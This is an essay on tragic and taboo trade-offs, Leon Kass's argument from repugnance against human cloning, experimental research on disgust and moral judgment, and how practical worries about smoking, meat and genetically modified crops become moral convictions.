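A *tragic trade-off* is a choice between two sacred values, like the choice between the two boys. People find it painful but legitimate, so one way to weaken a taboo is to show that keeping it also sacrifices something sacred.

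Suppose a government is considering paying $50,000 to anyone who donates a kidney, and officials expect this to produce 1,000 extra transplants a year. An economist and a doctor could describe the same payment, law and number of transplants differently. The economist might say that kidneys are scarce because the law holds their price at zero, and that $50 million a year would buy another thousand. In this description, the choice is between money and bodies. The doctor might say that a thousand patients will die next year because other ways of finding donors have failed, and that paying donors would save them. In this description, the choice is between patients' lives and the principle that nobody should sell part of a body.

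The doctor's version makes it respectable to consider the proposal at length, and it makes evidence relevant. If the argument is that payment would save lives, opponents have to care whether it would, and supporters have to answer a study showing that paid donors merely replace unpaid ones. In the economist's version, that study would be irrelevant to a person who objects to selling bodies.

According to Caplan's summary of Tetlock's research, about 90 percent of respondents opposed markets in organs and adoption rights. Tetlock then asked whether they would still object if the poor received vouchers, everyone had a generous minimum income, and every non-market method had failed. Most still objected, but opposition fell to 60 percent. Some of that drop probably came from the safeguards rather than the new description, since vouchers and a minimum income would change the proposal itself.

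Changing the description has other limits. *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) found that some people give up a sacred value more readily to prevent a loss than to obtain a gain, which would favor the doctor's version. But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reported experiments on environmental choices in which describing the same outcomes positively or negatively affected people with few protected values but not those with strong ones. A real conflict between two values may persuade people with strong protected values when new wording alone does not.

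Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues that taboos on weapons restrain wartime leaders much less when obeying them would violate another norm. One of his examples is General George Marshall, US Army chief of staff in the Second World War, who proposed using chemical weapons.

Societies also move the boundary over time, in both directions. Tetlock and colleagues note that feudal lords who needed money began selling land that had once been sacred. Americans, on the other hand, stopped accepting that a man could pay someone else to do his military service, which was still permissible at the time of the Civil War.

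Institutions often make taboo trade-offs without announcing them. A health agency with a fixed budget has to decide which treatments are too expensive, and each decision implies a price for a year of life. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) calls this shadow pricing and describes it as inevitable. Officials can make it less offensive by talking about "costs and benefits" and "analysis", which Scientific American describes as vague language that hides the exchange of something sacred for money. The public often accepts this, but a rival can work out the implied price and accuse officials of selling what they promised to protect.

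## Whether repugnance is a reason to prohibit a technology

The fact that people often condemn anyone who even considers certain trade-offs doesn't settle whether they are right to. *Repugnance* is strong revulsion at an act, and some philosophers offer it as evidence that the act is wrong. The best-known defense of this idea is an essay Leon Kass published in *The New Republic* in June 1997, a few months after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. Kass, a University of Chicago professor with degrees in medicine and biochemistry, later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics.

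In the expanded version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), he notes that people were calling human cloning "grotesque" and "revolting", though most of them could not say why. His argument from this reaction has roughly four steps:

1. Most people feel revulsion at the prospect of cloning a human being.
2. In some crucial cases, revulsion is a response to a real wrong that nobody can fully explain.
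3. Human cloning is one of those cases.
4. The revulsion is therefore evidence that cloning is wrong, and anyone who wants to dismiss it has the burden of proof.

If this is right, a society can prohibit cloning without first producing a complete argument against it.

For the second step, Kass relies on examples such as incest between a father and a consenting daughter, sex with animals, and eating human flesh. He doubts that anyone can give an argument "fully adequate" to the horror of these acts, but he doesn't think the lack of one makes the horror suspect. He distrusts people who explain the wrongness of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding. If those risks were the only reason, incest would be fine for a sterile couple, which few people believe.

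Kass also lists rape and murder, but these are weaker examples, because anyone can explain what is wrong with them by pointing to the victim. Even if revulsion is sometimes a sign of a wrong that people can't explain, it may not be one in the case of cloning. Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them, though he adds that this is not always an improvement. His case therefore depends heavily on the third step.

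### Objections that do not depend on disgust

Kass supports the third step with arguments that someone who felt no disgust could accept. One is that a cloned child would have trouble with identity, because the child's genes would have "already lived". People would always compare the child with the original, who might also be the child's parent. Family relationships would be confusing too. A girl cloned from her mother might regard her grandfather as her father, since he is the genetic father of her mother, who is also her genetic twin.

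Supporters of cloning reply that genes are not identity. Kass points out that they also insist nobody should be cloned without consent, and asks what Michael Jordan could object to if his clone had nothing to do with his identity. But Jordan could object on other grounds. A man can reasonably object if a clinic uses his sperm without permission, though nobody thinks the child shares his identity.

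Kass also objects that cloning would turn having children into manufacturing them. Ordinary parents create a child out of what they are, without choosing the result, while people who clone choose the child's entire genetic blueprint. Kass argues that a maker stands above the thing he makes, so even a single healthy clone would not begin life as its makers' equal. His last objection is that parents who picked a genotype because of what its first owner achieved would have expectations for the child, rather than the hopes most parents have. Kass calls such control "inherently despotic", even when the parents mean well.

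Evidence could help test some of these objections. The claim that cloned children would feel overshadowed is a prediction, and identical twins are a partial test of it. They share their genes and generally have no trouble being separate people, although neither twin grows up with a genetically identical predecessor. The manufacturing objection is closer to a pure moral prohibition, since evidence that clones were happy would not answer it. But critics can still ask whether its supporters apply it consistently. Kass thinks IVF and the genetic testing of embryos had already begun to turn reproduction into manufacture, yet he has no objection in principle to gene therapy on embryos before implantation, because it serves health.

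Kass criticized the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for recommending in 1997 a temporary ban on cloning based on safety. He complained that once cloning became safe, the commission would have "not one agreed-upon reason to object", and that such a position could not support a lasting prohibition. He wanted a permanent ban because he expected evidence to weaken the case for a temporary one.

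However, his own ban may be conditional. He admits that it might turn out to be a mistake, and says it would at least force supporters to show "what great social or medical good" only cloning could provide. Somebody might meet that demanding standard one day, and a ban that could then be lifted is somewhat at odds with his claim that cloning is "unethical in itself".

### Revulsion that people later rejected

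In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) and later work, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that disgust is a bad basis for law, partly because people have long used it to justify mistreating groups such as Jews, women and gay men. Revulsion also helped sustain American bans on interracial marriage. In a 1958 Gallup poll, 4 percent of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people, and sixteen states still banned them in 1967, when the Supreme Court struck the bans down.

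Under Kass's rule, supporters of interracial marriage in 1958 would have had the whole burden of proof. They had good arguments and might have won eventually, but until then the couples who married would have remained criminals. So the rule can do harm even if people are willing to listen to arguments against their revulsion.

One reply is that a few bad intuitions don't discredit the rest. People sometimes misjudge distances but still trust their eyes. Kass claimed wisdom for repugnance only in "crucial cases", so a list of past mistakes doesn't refute him. Reasoning has a poor record too, since many educated people once found the arguments for compulsory sterilization convincing.

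Another reply is that every moral argument eventually relies on an intuition. Someone who says bans on interracial marriage were wrong because they hurt people for no good reason assumes that such harm is wrong, and may be unable to prove it. The economist Bryan Caplan, responding to Kass on Econlib (2009), likewise holds that moral theories should begin with simple, concrete cases.

Philosophers who value rigorous argument often use intuitions in this way. Roache and Clarke's *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance* gives the example of Judith Jarvis Thomson's defense of abortion. Thomson asks readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. She expects them to feel that staying connected would be generous but not obligatory, and uses that reaction against the argument that a fetus's right to life is enough to make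 abortion wrong.

These replies show that nobody can do without intuitions, but not that disgust is as trustworthy as other intuitions. People can use a tape measure to check lengths they have judged by eye. Kass needs a comparable way to check repugnance but doesn't provide one.

### Where disgust comes from

Critics also distrust disgust because of its origins. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes two main theories. In one, disgust developed from the reflex of spitting out bitter and possibly poisonous food, and in the other, it evolved to keep people away from disease. In both, people later came to feel it about moral offenses too.

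A system for avoiding germs should produce many false alarms, because refusing safe food usually does less harm than eating something deadly. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues, people did not want to drink juice that a dead, sterilized cockroach had touched. Nussbaum contrasts disgust with anger. An angry person usually thinks that somebody has done damage, which other people can check, while a disgusted person thinks of contamination, which may be imaginary.

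Roache and Clarke apply this kind of reasoning to incest. They think the aversion probably evolved to prevent inbreeding, and that it misfires when the couple cannot conceive. Kass holds almost the reverse view. He takes the horror people still feel when there is no genetic risk as a sign that genetic risk was never the whole objection.

The evolutionary origin of revulsion doesn't by itself show whether revulsion is evidence that a technology is wrong. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped people pass on their genes, but few people would conclude that parents who love an adopted child are making a mistake. The answer depends on whether people would feel the same revulsion if the act were harmless and right. The likelihood ratio applies here as it does to safety records. Suppose people recoil from 90 percent of the new reproductive techniques that are wrong and from 60 percent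 of those that are not. Revulsion is then 1.5 times as likely if a technique is wrong, so someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that it was wrong should raise that to 60 percent. If people recoil from nearly every new technique, right or wrong, their revulsion is almost no evidence.

Kass denies that people object to cloning merely because it is new. But many of them felt similarly about IVF before they got used to it, so the denial needs more support than he gives it.

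*The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research* (Clark and Fessler, 2014) defends disgust as morally beneficial and argues that its critics have brought liberal values into what should be a more neutral inquiry. This may be true of some critics, but the objection that disgust produces false alarms doesn't depend on liberal values.

### What the experiments found

Some psychologists have tested whether people hold moral convictions they can't explain. Around 2000, Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said this was wrong. When they gave reasons, such as the danger of birth defects, an interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many eventually admitted they had no reason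 but still thought it was wrong. Haidt called this reaction *moral dumbfounding*.

This doesn't favor either Kass or his critics, because a person who can't justify a belief may still be right. Kass could take it as support for his second step, and his critics could take it as showing that people condemn things for no reason.

Edward Royzman and his colleagues later questioned whether the students were dumbfounded at all. In a 2015 study, they found that many participants did not believe the story's assurances that nobody would be harmed, and others thought that breaking a moral rule was reason enough to condemn the act. Once the researchers excluded these people, almost nobody condemned it without a reason. Landy and Goodwin describe a related study, in which participants had to say whether someone should commit incest to prevent a serious harm. Their answers depended mainly on which choice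 they thought would do less harm, and less on how disgusted they felt.

If Royzman is right, surveys in which people imagine perfectly safe cloning may overstate how many would object to it on moral grounds even if it were safe. Some respondents probably don't believe it would be perfectly safe, and their opposition might weaken if they saw real evidence that it was.

Other researchers have tested whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher. They usually expose people to something disgusting but irrelevant, such as a foul smell, a filthy desk or a film scene set in a filthy toilet, then ask how wrong various acts are. Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such experiments, 19 of them unpublished, and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. If the standard deviation on a 100-point scale of wrongness is 20 points, disgust adds about 2 points. The effect vanished after they corrected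 for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

They regard even 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the experiments also failed to separate disgust from annoyance. A person who has to work at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and that annoyance could make their later judgments harsher even if disgust has no effect.

The effect seemed larger when the disgust came from tastes and smells. In a 2011 experiment with 57 people, those who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged acts such as shoplifting 1.09 standard deviations more harshly than those who drank water. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies. Their paper, *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, reports little to no support for the original result.

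A newer review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), is more favorable to the idea. It reports an overall effect of 0.40, but that figure includes correlations between people's general sensitivity to disgust and their moral views. The studies of temporary disgust are a better comparison.

| Studies of temporary disgust | Average effect, in standard deviations |
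|---|---|
| Landy and Goodwin, all 50 | 0.11 |
| Landy and Goodwin, 31 published | 0.17 |
| Landy and Goodwin, 19 unpublished | 0.03 |
| Landy and Goodwin, published studies after correction for publication bias | −0.01 |
| Salvo and colleagues, 61 peer-reviewed | 0.30 |

Salvo and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias, but they left out unpublished work, where the earlier review had found almost no effect. Results also varied widely across the studies they included. The true effect of unrelated disgust is probably small and may be zero.

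People who are easily disgusted tend to condemn more. Donner, Azaad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 in *Specificity Versus Generality* (2022), using data from more than 72,000 people. However, *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2017) reports that people sensitive to many other feelings also make more extreme judgments, and not only about morality. So the correlation may have little to do with disgust in particular.

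The philosopher Joshua May uses this kind of evidence against Kass in *Repugnance as Performance Error* (May, 2016). He argues that disgust affects moral judgment much as fatigue does. Fatigue may make a judge harsher, but it isn't a source of moral knowledge. If May is right, people are mostly disgusted by cloning because they already think it is wrong, and their disgust is not a further reason to think so.

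Kass can reasonably answer that he never claimed wisdom for the disgust people feel at a dirty desk. He meant horror at the act itself, and these experiments deliberately used disgust from an unrelated source. The results are also a problem for some of his critics, because if disgust hardly changes moral judgments, it is harder to dismiss opposition to cloning as a side effect of an instinct for avoiding germs.

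### Telling wise repugnance from unwise

The philosopher Mary Midgley makes a more modest case for what she calls the "yuk factor". In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), she argues that people shouldn't dismiss a gut reaction to biotechnology as "mere feeling", because it sometimes comes from a legitimate objection. With time, they can spell the objection out, weigh it, and accept or reject it. Eckl develops her view in discussing farm animal breeding, and treats reasoning as something well-ordered emotions can do. Midgley's position is easier to defend than Kass's because she expects the reasons to appear eventually. If years of effort produce none, her view gives people grounds to drop the objection, while Kass can still say that the wrong is too deep to put into words.

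Roache and Clarke also take a middle position, in a paper about human enhancement, which means using medicine or technology to raise people's abilities above normal. They reject both Kass's trust in repugnance and the philosopher Peter Singer's view that moral intuitions deserve no weight. Intuitions are often reliable, they argue, but people should be suspicious of one that

- is obviously false or inconsistent
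- conflicts with their more basic beliefs
- is hard to explain or defend
- concerns a situation outside everyday life

Roache and Clarke think intuitions against enhancement have several of these faults. They suspect that people overestimate the danger of enhancement because frightening examples come to mind easily. Almost everyone has heard of *Brave New World*, which Kass mentions, while few people can name a story in which enhancement turns out well. Roache and Clarke conclude that there is "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance".

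Their third warning sign is unfair to Kass, since he says the deepest wrongs are the ones people can't explain. The sign would count against revulsion at consensual incest as much as revulsion at cloning. Inconsistency is a better test because it doesn't require anyone to put the whole objection into words. If someone is horrified that cloning would let parents choose their child's genes but doesn't mind parents choosing a sperm donor for his height and education, they should be able to point to a relevant difference.

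Whether revulsion fades with experience is a less reliable test, because revulsion at a practice may fade when people learn that it is harmless or when they stop noticing the harm. Kass quotes a Dostoevsky character who says that man gets used to everything. People got used to slavery, for example, even though it was still harmful.

In *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, McConnell and Kennett (2016) hold that intuitions deserve trust only after long training through reflection. They think repugnance can be a reason for caution but cannot end the discussion.

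Some conservatives fear that discussing a taboo undermines it. Roache and Clarke quote Yuval Levin, who argues that a taboo draws its authority from reverence and slowly disappears once people start listing its pros and cons. If he is right, a prohibition based on repugnance is strongest while nobody asks for reasons, and defending it in public may weaken it. Levin still thinks conservatives in a democracy have no choice but to argue. According to Roache and Clarke, conservatives who don't argue will lose by default, as people adopt new enhancements and stop finding them repugnant.

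### Prohibition in a pluralist state

Even if repugnance is some evidence that an act is wrong, that doesn't mean the state should forbid the act. Citizens of a pluralist state disagree about religion and morality, and a ban forces some of them to live by other people's convictions. Roache and Clarke say that people in most Western societies expect the state to restrict competent adults only for compelling reasons, usually serious harm to others. They knew of no enhancement that was restricted because of its effect on human nature.

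Kass replies that states already forbid incest and polygamy without violating anyone's basic right to reproduce. Many pluralist states also ban sex with animals and the mutilation of corpses, though few voters could fully justify these bans. These laws cause little conflict because hardly anyone wants to do what they forbid. A ban on cloning or enhancement would be harder to justify to an infertile couple or a patient who wanted the technology and saw nothing wrong with it.

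Lawyers debated whether disgust can justify a ban long before Dolly the sheep was cloned. In 1959 the British judge Patrick Devlin argued that a society may use criminal law to protect its shared morality, and that real disgust among ordinary people is a sign that a practice is more than the society can tolerate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that societies can change their morals without falling apart. Their dispute was largely about homosexuality, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down Texas's law against gay sex, holding that a majority's traditional belief that a practice is immoral is not a sufficient reason to prohibit it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum would still let the law protect people from some kinds of disgust, such as disgust at a neighbor's terrible smell, because the smell itself bothers someone who can't avoid it.

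The strongest objection to a ban based on unexplained revulsion is that its opponents have no argument to answer. If the government says that cloned children would be unhealthy, opponents can look for evidence that the children would be healthy, and if it says that cloning treats children as products, they can argue that it doesn't. If it says only that most people are horrified, they can do little except wait for the horror to fade. Repugnance may be enough to justify a pause, or a refusal to spend public money, while people work out what they object to, but a permanent criminal ban needs reasons that its opponents can dispute.

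The economist Alvin Roth has explained why such bans are common without claiming that they are right. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), he discusses transactions that some people want to make and others want to prevent. California voters, for example, banned the sale of horse meat for human consumption in 1998, though it is eaten in many other countries. Like sacred values, repugnance can shift in either direction. Charging interest on loans became respectable in many societies, while indentured servitude became unacceptable.

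Roth argues that repugnance can limit markets as effectively as a technical obstacle, so economists should take it seriously even if they don't share it. But his account applies equally well to bans most people now approve of and bans they regret. Bans on interracial marriage, for example, stopped willing couples from marrying because other people objected, so explaining a ban by repugnance doesn't justify it.

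Alvin Roth's work suggests an alternative to arguing about whether the revulsion is wise. Nearly every country forbids selling a kidney, though people who donate one are widely admired. Roth helped design exchanges for patients whose willing donors are a poor medical match. One patient's donor gives a kidney to a second patient, whose own donor gives one to the first. Both patients get a transplant without the payment that most people object to, so nobody has to persuade them that selling kidneys is acceptable.

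## How concern about risk becomes moral conviction

Many people thought human cloning was wrong as soon as they heard about Dolly the sheep. Other objections begin as practical worries and turn moral later. *Moralization* is the process by which a preference or a practical worry becomes a matter of right and wrong. A restriction that lawmakers adopted to deal with a hazard may then stay in force because it has gained supporters who would keep it even without the hazard.

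Abortion came to be widely seen as a moral issue in the United States. According to *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), the United States once had no legal limits on abortion, and the first limits had more to do with doctors' wish to fend off midwives and homeopaths than with morality. By 2019, only 31 percent of Americans said abortion was not a moral issue.

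### Two kinds of vegetarian

The psychologist Paul Rozin studied moralization by comparing people who avoid the same food for different reasons. *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin, Markwith and Stoess, 1997) used a 1987 survey to compare 36 people who had first turned against meat for moral or environmental reasons with 26 who had done so for their health.

The moral group found meat more disgusting than the health group did, averaging 9.9 against 6.9 on a combined measure. When asked to imagine that a drop of meat broth, too small to taste, had fallen into a soup they liked, people with stronger moral reasons for avoiding meat liked the idea of that soup less. The two groups felt much the same about meat's taste and smell, so the disgust probably came from what meat is and where it comes from.

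Moral vegetarians also had more reasons for avoiding meat than health vegetarians did. They were more likely to believe, for example, that eating meat makes people aggressive. Rozin and his colleagues explain that people want their moral views to be consistent, so they look for arguments that support them. People don't do this for ordinary preferences, such as preferring eggplant to olives. Health vegetarians, however, may be "looking for information that will absolve meat".

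If a large trial found that meat is healthy, someone who gave it up to protect their heart could start eating it again, but the trial would be irrelevant to someone who objects to killing animals. Someone who gave up meat for their health and later came to object to the killing would still avoid it, even though their original reason was gone.

That example is hypothetical, because Rozin and colleagues didn't give anyone new evidence about meat. They also surveyed a small group of volunteers only once, so they couldn't tell whether moral views had produced the disgust or followed it.

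### What pushes people to moralize

In *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (2019), Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues followed people over time. In their model, moralization starts when someone sees something upsetting, such as a film about factory farms. The film arouses emotions like guilt and disgust, and may lead the viewer to connect the issue with a principle they already hold, such as that cruelty is wrong. Rozin called making this connection *moral piggybacking*. Pleasure, habit and the wish to fit in work against moralization, and some people rebel against any obvious attempt to change their minds. The view a person ends up with is their starting point the next time the issue comes up.

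In one of the three studies, 239 American meat eaters watched videos about animal suffering over about a month and answered four surveys. The researchers then grouped them by how their answers had changed:

- 57 people came to see eating meat in more moral terms, by an average of 0.41 points per survey
- 46 people hardly changed
- 136 people saw it in slightly less moral terms, by an average of 0.05 points per survey

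The first group was more willing to become vegetarian, averaging 2.74 on a five-point scale against 1.33 for the last group. So the videos seem to have had a real effect on about a quarter of the audience and little or none on the rest. But because everyone watched them, the study can't show how many people would have changed without them.

Another of the studies followed 350 people who at first said eating meat was not immoral at all. Those who came to believe that animals suffer more also moralized eating meat more. But this belief no longer predicted moralization once the researchers accounted for emotions and moral piggybacking. Learning about a harm may therefore matter mainly because it makes people feel guilty or reminds them of a principle.

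Researchers disagree about whether emotion or perceived harm plays the larger role in creating moral conviction. *Attitude Moralization* (Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, 2018) describes experiments in which people saw disturbing pictures for a fraction of a second. Pictures of aborted fetuses strengthened moral conviction about abortion if people saw them long enough to recognize them. Pictures of abused animals and overflowing toilets did not, although they were also disgusting. In a follow-up, disgust, but not perceived harm, explained the effect. However, *The roles of disgust and harm perception in political attitude moralization* (Wisneski, Hanson and Morgan, 2020) found nearly the opposite.

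| Issue | What predicted moralization | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion, in the picture experiments | Disgust | Perceived harm, anger |
| Candidates in the 2012 US presidential election | Enthusiasm, hostility | Perceived harms and benefits, fear |
| Eating meat, in the study of 350 people | Guilt, disgust and similar emotions; moral piggybacking | Perceived suffering, after accounting for the other two |
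| Political attitudes, in the 2020 study | Perceived harm | Disgust, anger, sadness |

The 2020 result is weaker than it looks because the researchers found the link with harm in an unplanned analysis, and their planned attempt to make some participants feel disgust failed.

Skitka and colleagues suggest that what makes people moralize an issue depends on whether they already recognize that it could be a moral one. Most Americans think of eating meat as a matter of taste, so they first have to recognize that it could be a moral issue, which usually takes information about harm. Nearly everyone already knows that abortion is a moral issue for many people, so a shocking picture can be enough to strengthen their views. If this is right, opponents of an unfamiliar technology would have to begin with claims about harm and could rely more on emotion later. The explanation is plausible, but psychologists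 devised it after seeing the conflicting results.

There is less evidence about group identity. Some psychologists propose that people moralize an issue when a rival group seems to intend harm to people they care about. Loyalty can also prevent moralization, as when everyone in a person's family eats meat. Rozin and his colleagues add that moralization seems more likely when an activity harms children, or when the people who do it already belong to a stigmatized minority.

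### From a smoker's risk to a public wrong

In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. This was a risk to the smoker, and many Americans still considered smoking a personal choice. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that tobacco smoke also causes lung cancer in nonsmokers.

Rozin and his colleagues argue that the debate over passive smoking turned smoking from a bad habit into an immoral act, because Americans generally think it is wrong to harm other people. Governments and employers found it easier to ban smoking, and strangers felt entitled to complain about it. Rozin and his colleagues also suspect that people became more irritated by smoke in their eyes and more disgusted by ash and cigarette butts.

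In 1999 Rozin and Singh published a survey of Americans' views on smoking. According to Feinberg and colleagues' account of the survey, people who found smoking disgusting were especially likely to call it immoral, and disgust predicted this judgment better than the belief that smoking is harmful. This would make sense if evidence of harm first led people to see smoking as a moral issue and emotion later became the stronger influence, but a single survey can't establish that order.

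Blaming the companies that profited from smoking may also have helped make it a moral issue. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the big tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. People who had seen smoking as an unfortunate addiction could now see it as something greedy companies did to their customers. None of the moralization studies described here measured how much such blame contributes.

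Concern about the risk of smoking became a moral objection, but the history of smoking can't show whether that objection would survive a refutation of the risk, because the risk was real.

### What moral conviction adds to a strong opinion

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, measures *moral conviction* by asking people how much their feelings about an issue reflect their core moral beliefs. Respondents decide for themselves whether an issue is moral, so two people who support the same ban can get very different scores. She measures conviction separately from people's certainty and how important they think the issue is, and many of the effects of conviction remain after researchers control for both.

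People with stronger moral convictions about an issue tend to believe more strongly that their position is objectively true (the correlation across 21 issues was 0.50). They are also less willing to compromise. In bargaining games about political issues, they made more aggressive demands and settled less often with someone they thought disagreed with them.

People with strong moral convictions also defer less to authority. When the US Supreme Court ruled on physician-assisted suicide in 2006, people's moral convictions about the practice were a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the court. Fair procedure also does little to make people with such convictions accept a decision. In one experiment, a group decided which charity would receive a donation, and only some participants had a say. Those with strong convictions about abortion judged the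 decision only by whether the charity shared their position.

This matters for any restriction that is supposed to end when experts or officials finish a review, such as the 2014 pause on funding for pathogen research. Someone who supports a restriction for practical reasons may accept the reviewers' conclusion because they trust the process, while someone with a moral conviction is more likely to decide whether to trust the reviewers based on what they conclude.

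Moral conviction can also come before the belief in harm. In the 2012 election study, people with stronger moral convictions about the candidates early in the campaign later saw more harm in electing the one they opposed. People who moralize a technology may likewise come to believe in new dangers, and refuting the first would leave the others in place. They may sincerely see the harms they describe. However, this evidence comes from studies of candidates and meat, and neither measured opposition after a risk was refuted.

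Moral attitudes seem to last longer than other attitudes. Luttrell and Togans (2021) found them more stable over time, though the size of the difference varied by topic. In an earlier experiment by Luttrell and other colleagues, people became harder to persuade after the researchers led them to think their opinion had a moral basis.

### Whether harm remains the engine

Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that perceived harm drives all moral judgment. In their theory, people condemn an act when it breaks a norm, feels bad, and seems to involve someone intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim. The culprit can be a company or a government, and the victim can be an animal, a future generation or even a person's soul. People judge by the harm they intuitively perceive, whether or not a scientist could detect it.

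According to the theory, people judge an act wrong when it seems harmful, and they also perceive harm in acts that seem wrong. Each judgment can strengthen the other, so opposition can grow without new evidence.

Both this theory and its rivals can therefore explain why people find new harms after they moralize something, but they disagree about whether those harms support the moral judgment. If the judgment comes from emotion or from a rule, the harms may be excuses that people think of afterwards, in which case refuting them will not change the judgment. If Schein and Gray are right, perceived harm supports the condemnation, which should weaken once people truly stop perceiving harm.

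In an experiment that Schein and Gray report, participants saw more harm in supposedly harmless offenses, such as rubbing feces on a Bible, when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think. This counts against the idea that the harms are excuses, since people should need time to invent excuses. Schein and Gray also report that perceived harm predicts moral opposition to genetically modified food much better than disgust does.

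To separate the theories, researchers would have to remove the perceived harm and see whether people still condemn the practice. Meat grown from animal cells might provide such a test, because some moral vegetarians might come to believe that no animal suffers or dies for it. It would count against the harm theory if they saw no victim, even in a quick judgment, and still thought eating it was wrong, and against the emotion theory if their objection faded while they still found meat disgusting.

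The test would work only if the researchers measured perceived harm separately from condemnation. Otherwise a defender of the harm theory could always say that people who still object must perceive some hidden harm. Counting damage to the soul as harm makes the theory harder to refute.

Gray's group has since tried to reconcile the two sides. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* treats harm as an intuitive perception and distinguishes gut feelings from people's ratings of how an act makes them feel. This distinction may explain some of the conflicting results, because a person who calls meat "disgusting" on a questionnaire may be expressing disapproval rather than nausea.

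Even if the harm theory is right, a safety study may not end opposition. Schein and Gray compare intuitive perceptions of harm to a fear of flying. Many nervous passengers know that flying is safe but are still afraid.

### How attitudes lose their moral character

Moralization can also reverse, which psychologists call *demoralization*. In 1997, Rozin and his colleagues thought this was happening in American attitudes to divorce and marijuana. Schein and Gray describe a longer example, the moral objection to masturbation. In the early 1700s, an anonymous pamphlet warned that masturbation had frightful consequences and started a moral panic in many countries. As late as 1890, John Harvey Kellogg quoted a claim that neither plague nor war had done humanity so much damage. The objection faded in the twentieth century, as sex became a more ordinary subject and people began to worry about the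 harm sexual shame does.

In that case, a false health claim helped support a moral judgment for roughly two centuries. It isn't clear what ended the judgment, because people became more familiar with the subject at about the same time as they changed their minds about the harm.

Experiments provide only weak evidence about what causes demoralization, but personal benefit may be one cause. Skitka and colleagues cite a 2015 study suggesting that moral convictions are weaker when they conflict with people's financial interests, and Feinberg's participants moralized meat less if they found it tasty. This suggests that a technology many people enjoy or earn money from will be harder to moralize, and perhaps easier to demoralize.

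People with strong moral convictions tend to resist arguments about costs and benefits, and respond better to moral arguments for the other side. Shocking them with emotional material from the other side may backfire and strengthen their convictions.

Nobody knows how often demoralization happens. Skitka and colleagues found almost no research designed to study it, and the historical examples are a biased sample because people looking for them pick attitudes that changed. The 136 people in Feinberg's study who moved away from a moral view of meat are also poor examples. They all ate meat when the study began, so most probably had little moral objection to lose.

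## Why opposition to genetically modified crops outlasted the safety findings

Genetically modified crops are a better case than smoking for testing whether a moral objection survives when the feared harm does not appear. Scientists make most of them by inserting a gene from another organism, such as a bacterial gene that makes maize poisonous to caterpillars. Farmers began growing them widely in the mid-1990s. Researchers have not confirmed any harm to the people who eat them, but many people still want them banned.

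### What the safety findings cover

The best-known assessment is the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), which found no convincing evidence that the crops on sale were worse for human health than conventional ones. The report also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten modified food for about twenty years, with trends in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no pattern of differences suggesting that the food caused disease, though such a comparison would probably miss a small effect.

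*Rationalizing the GMO Debate* reports that long-term studies have found no validated evidence that modified crops do more harm than crops bred in other ways. This finding applies only to crops already studied, so a plant with a new protein needs its own tests. The National Academies also reported that weeds and insects had evolved resistance to the chemicals and toxins used with modified crops, which is a serious problem for farming. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, a 2022 review, describes agreement on safety as high but notes that some European scientists still question whether the crops are safe.

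The public is much less convinced than scientists that genetically modified food is safe. In a 2015 Pew Research Center report, 37 percent of American adults thought it was safe to eat, compared with 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, note that this was the largest gap on any issue in the survey, including climate change and evolution. When Pew surveyed 20 countries in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48 percent called genetically modified food unsafe and 13 percent called it safe.

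*Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) reports that 76 percent of 636 people surveyed in Germany opposed engineering plants for food, though 32 percent of the sample only leaned against it and the survey had no neutral option. The paper also cites two European Union surveys as a sign that concern has dropped. In the 2013 survey, 61 percent of people felt uneasy about modified food, and in the 2019 survey, 27 percent named it as a main concern. But someone can be uneasy about modified food without ranking it among their main concerns, so the two figures don't show how much opinion changed.

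### How many opponents call their opposition absolute

Scott and colleagues suspected that many opponents weren't weighing risks and benefits. In 2013 they surveyed Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. After they dropped 56 people who contradicted themselves, 64 percent of the rest opposed genetic modification. The researchers call 71 percent of these opponents absolutists because they agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks", wording taken from research on protected values.

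The question concerned "genetically engineering plants and animals", so the count may have included some people who object to altering animals but would eat a modified tomato.

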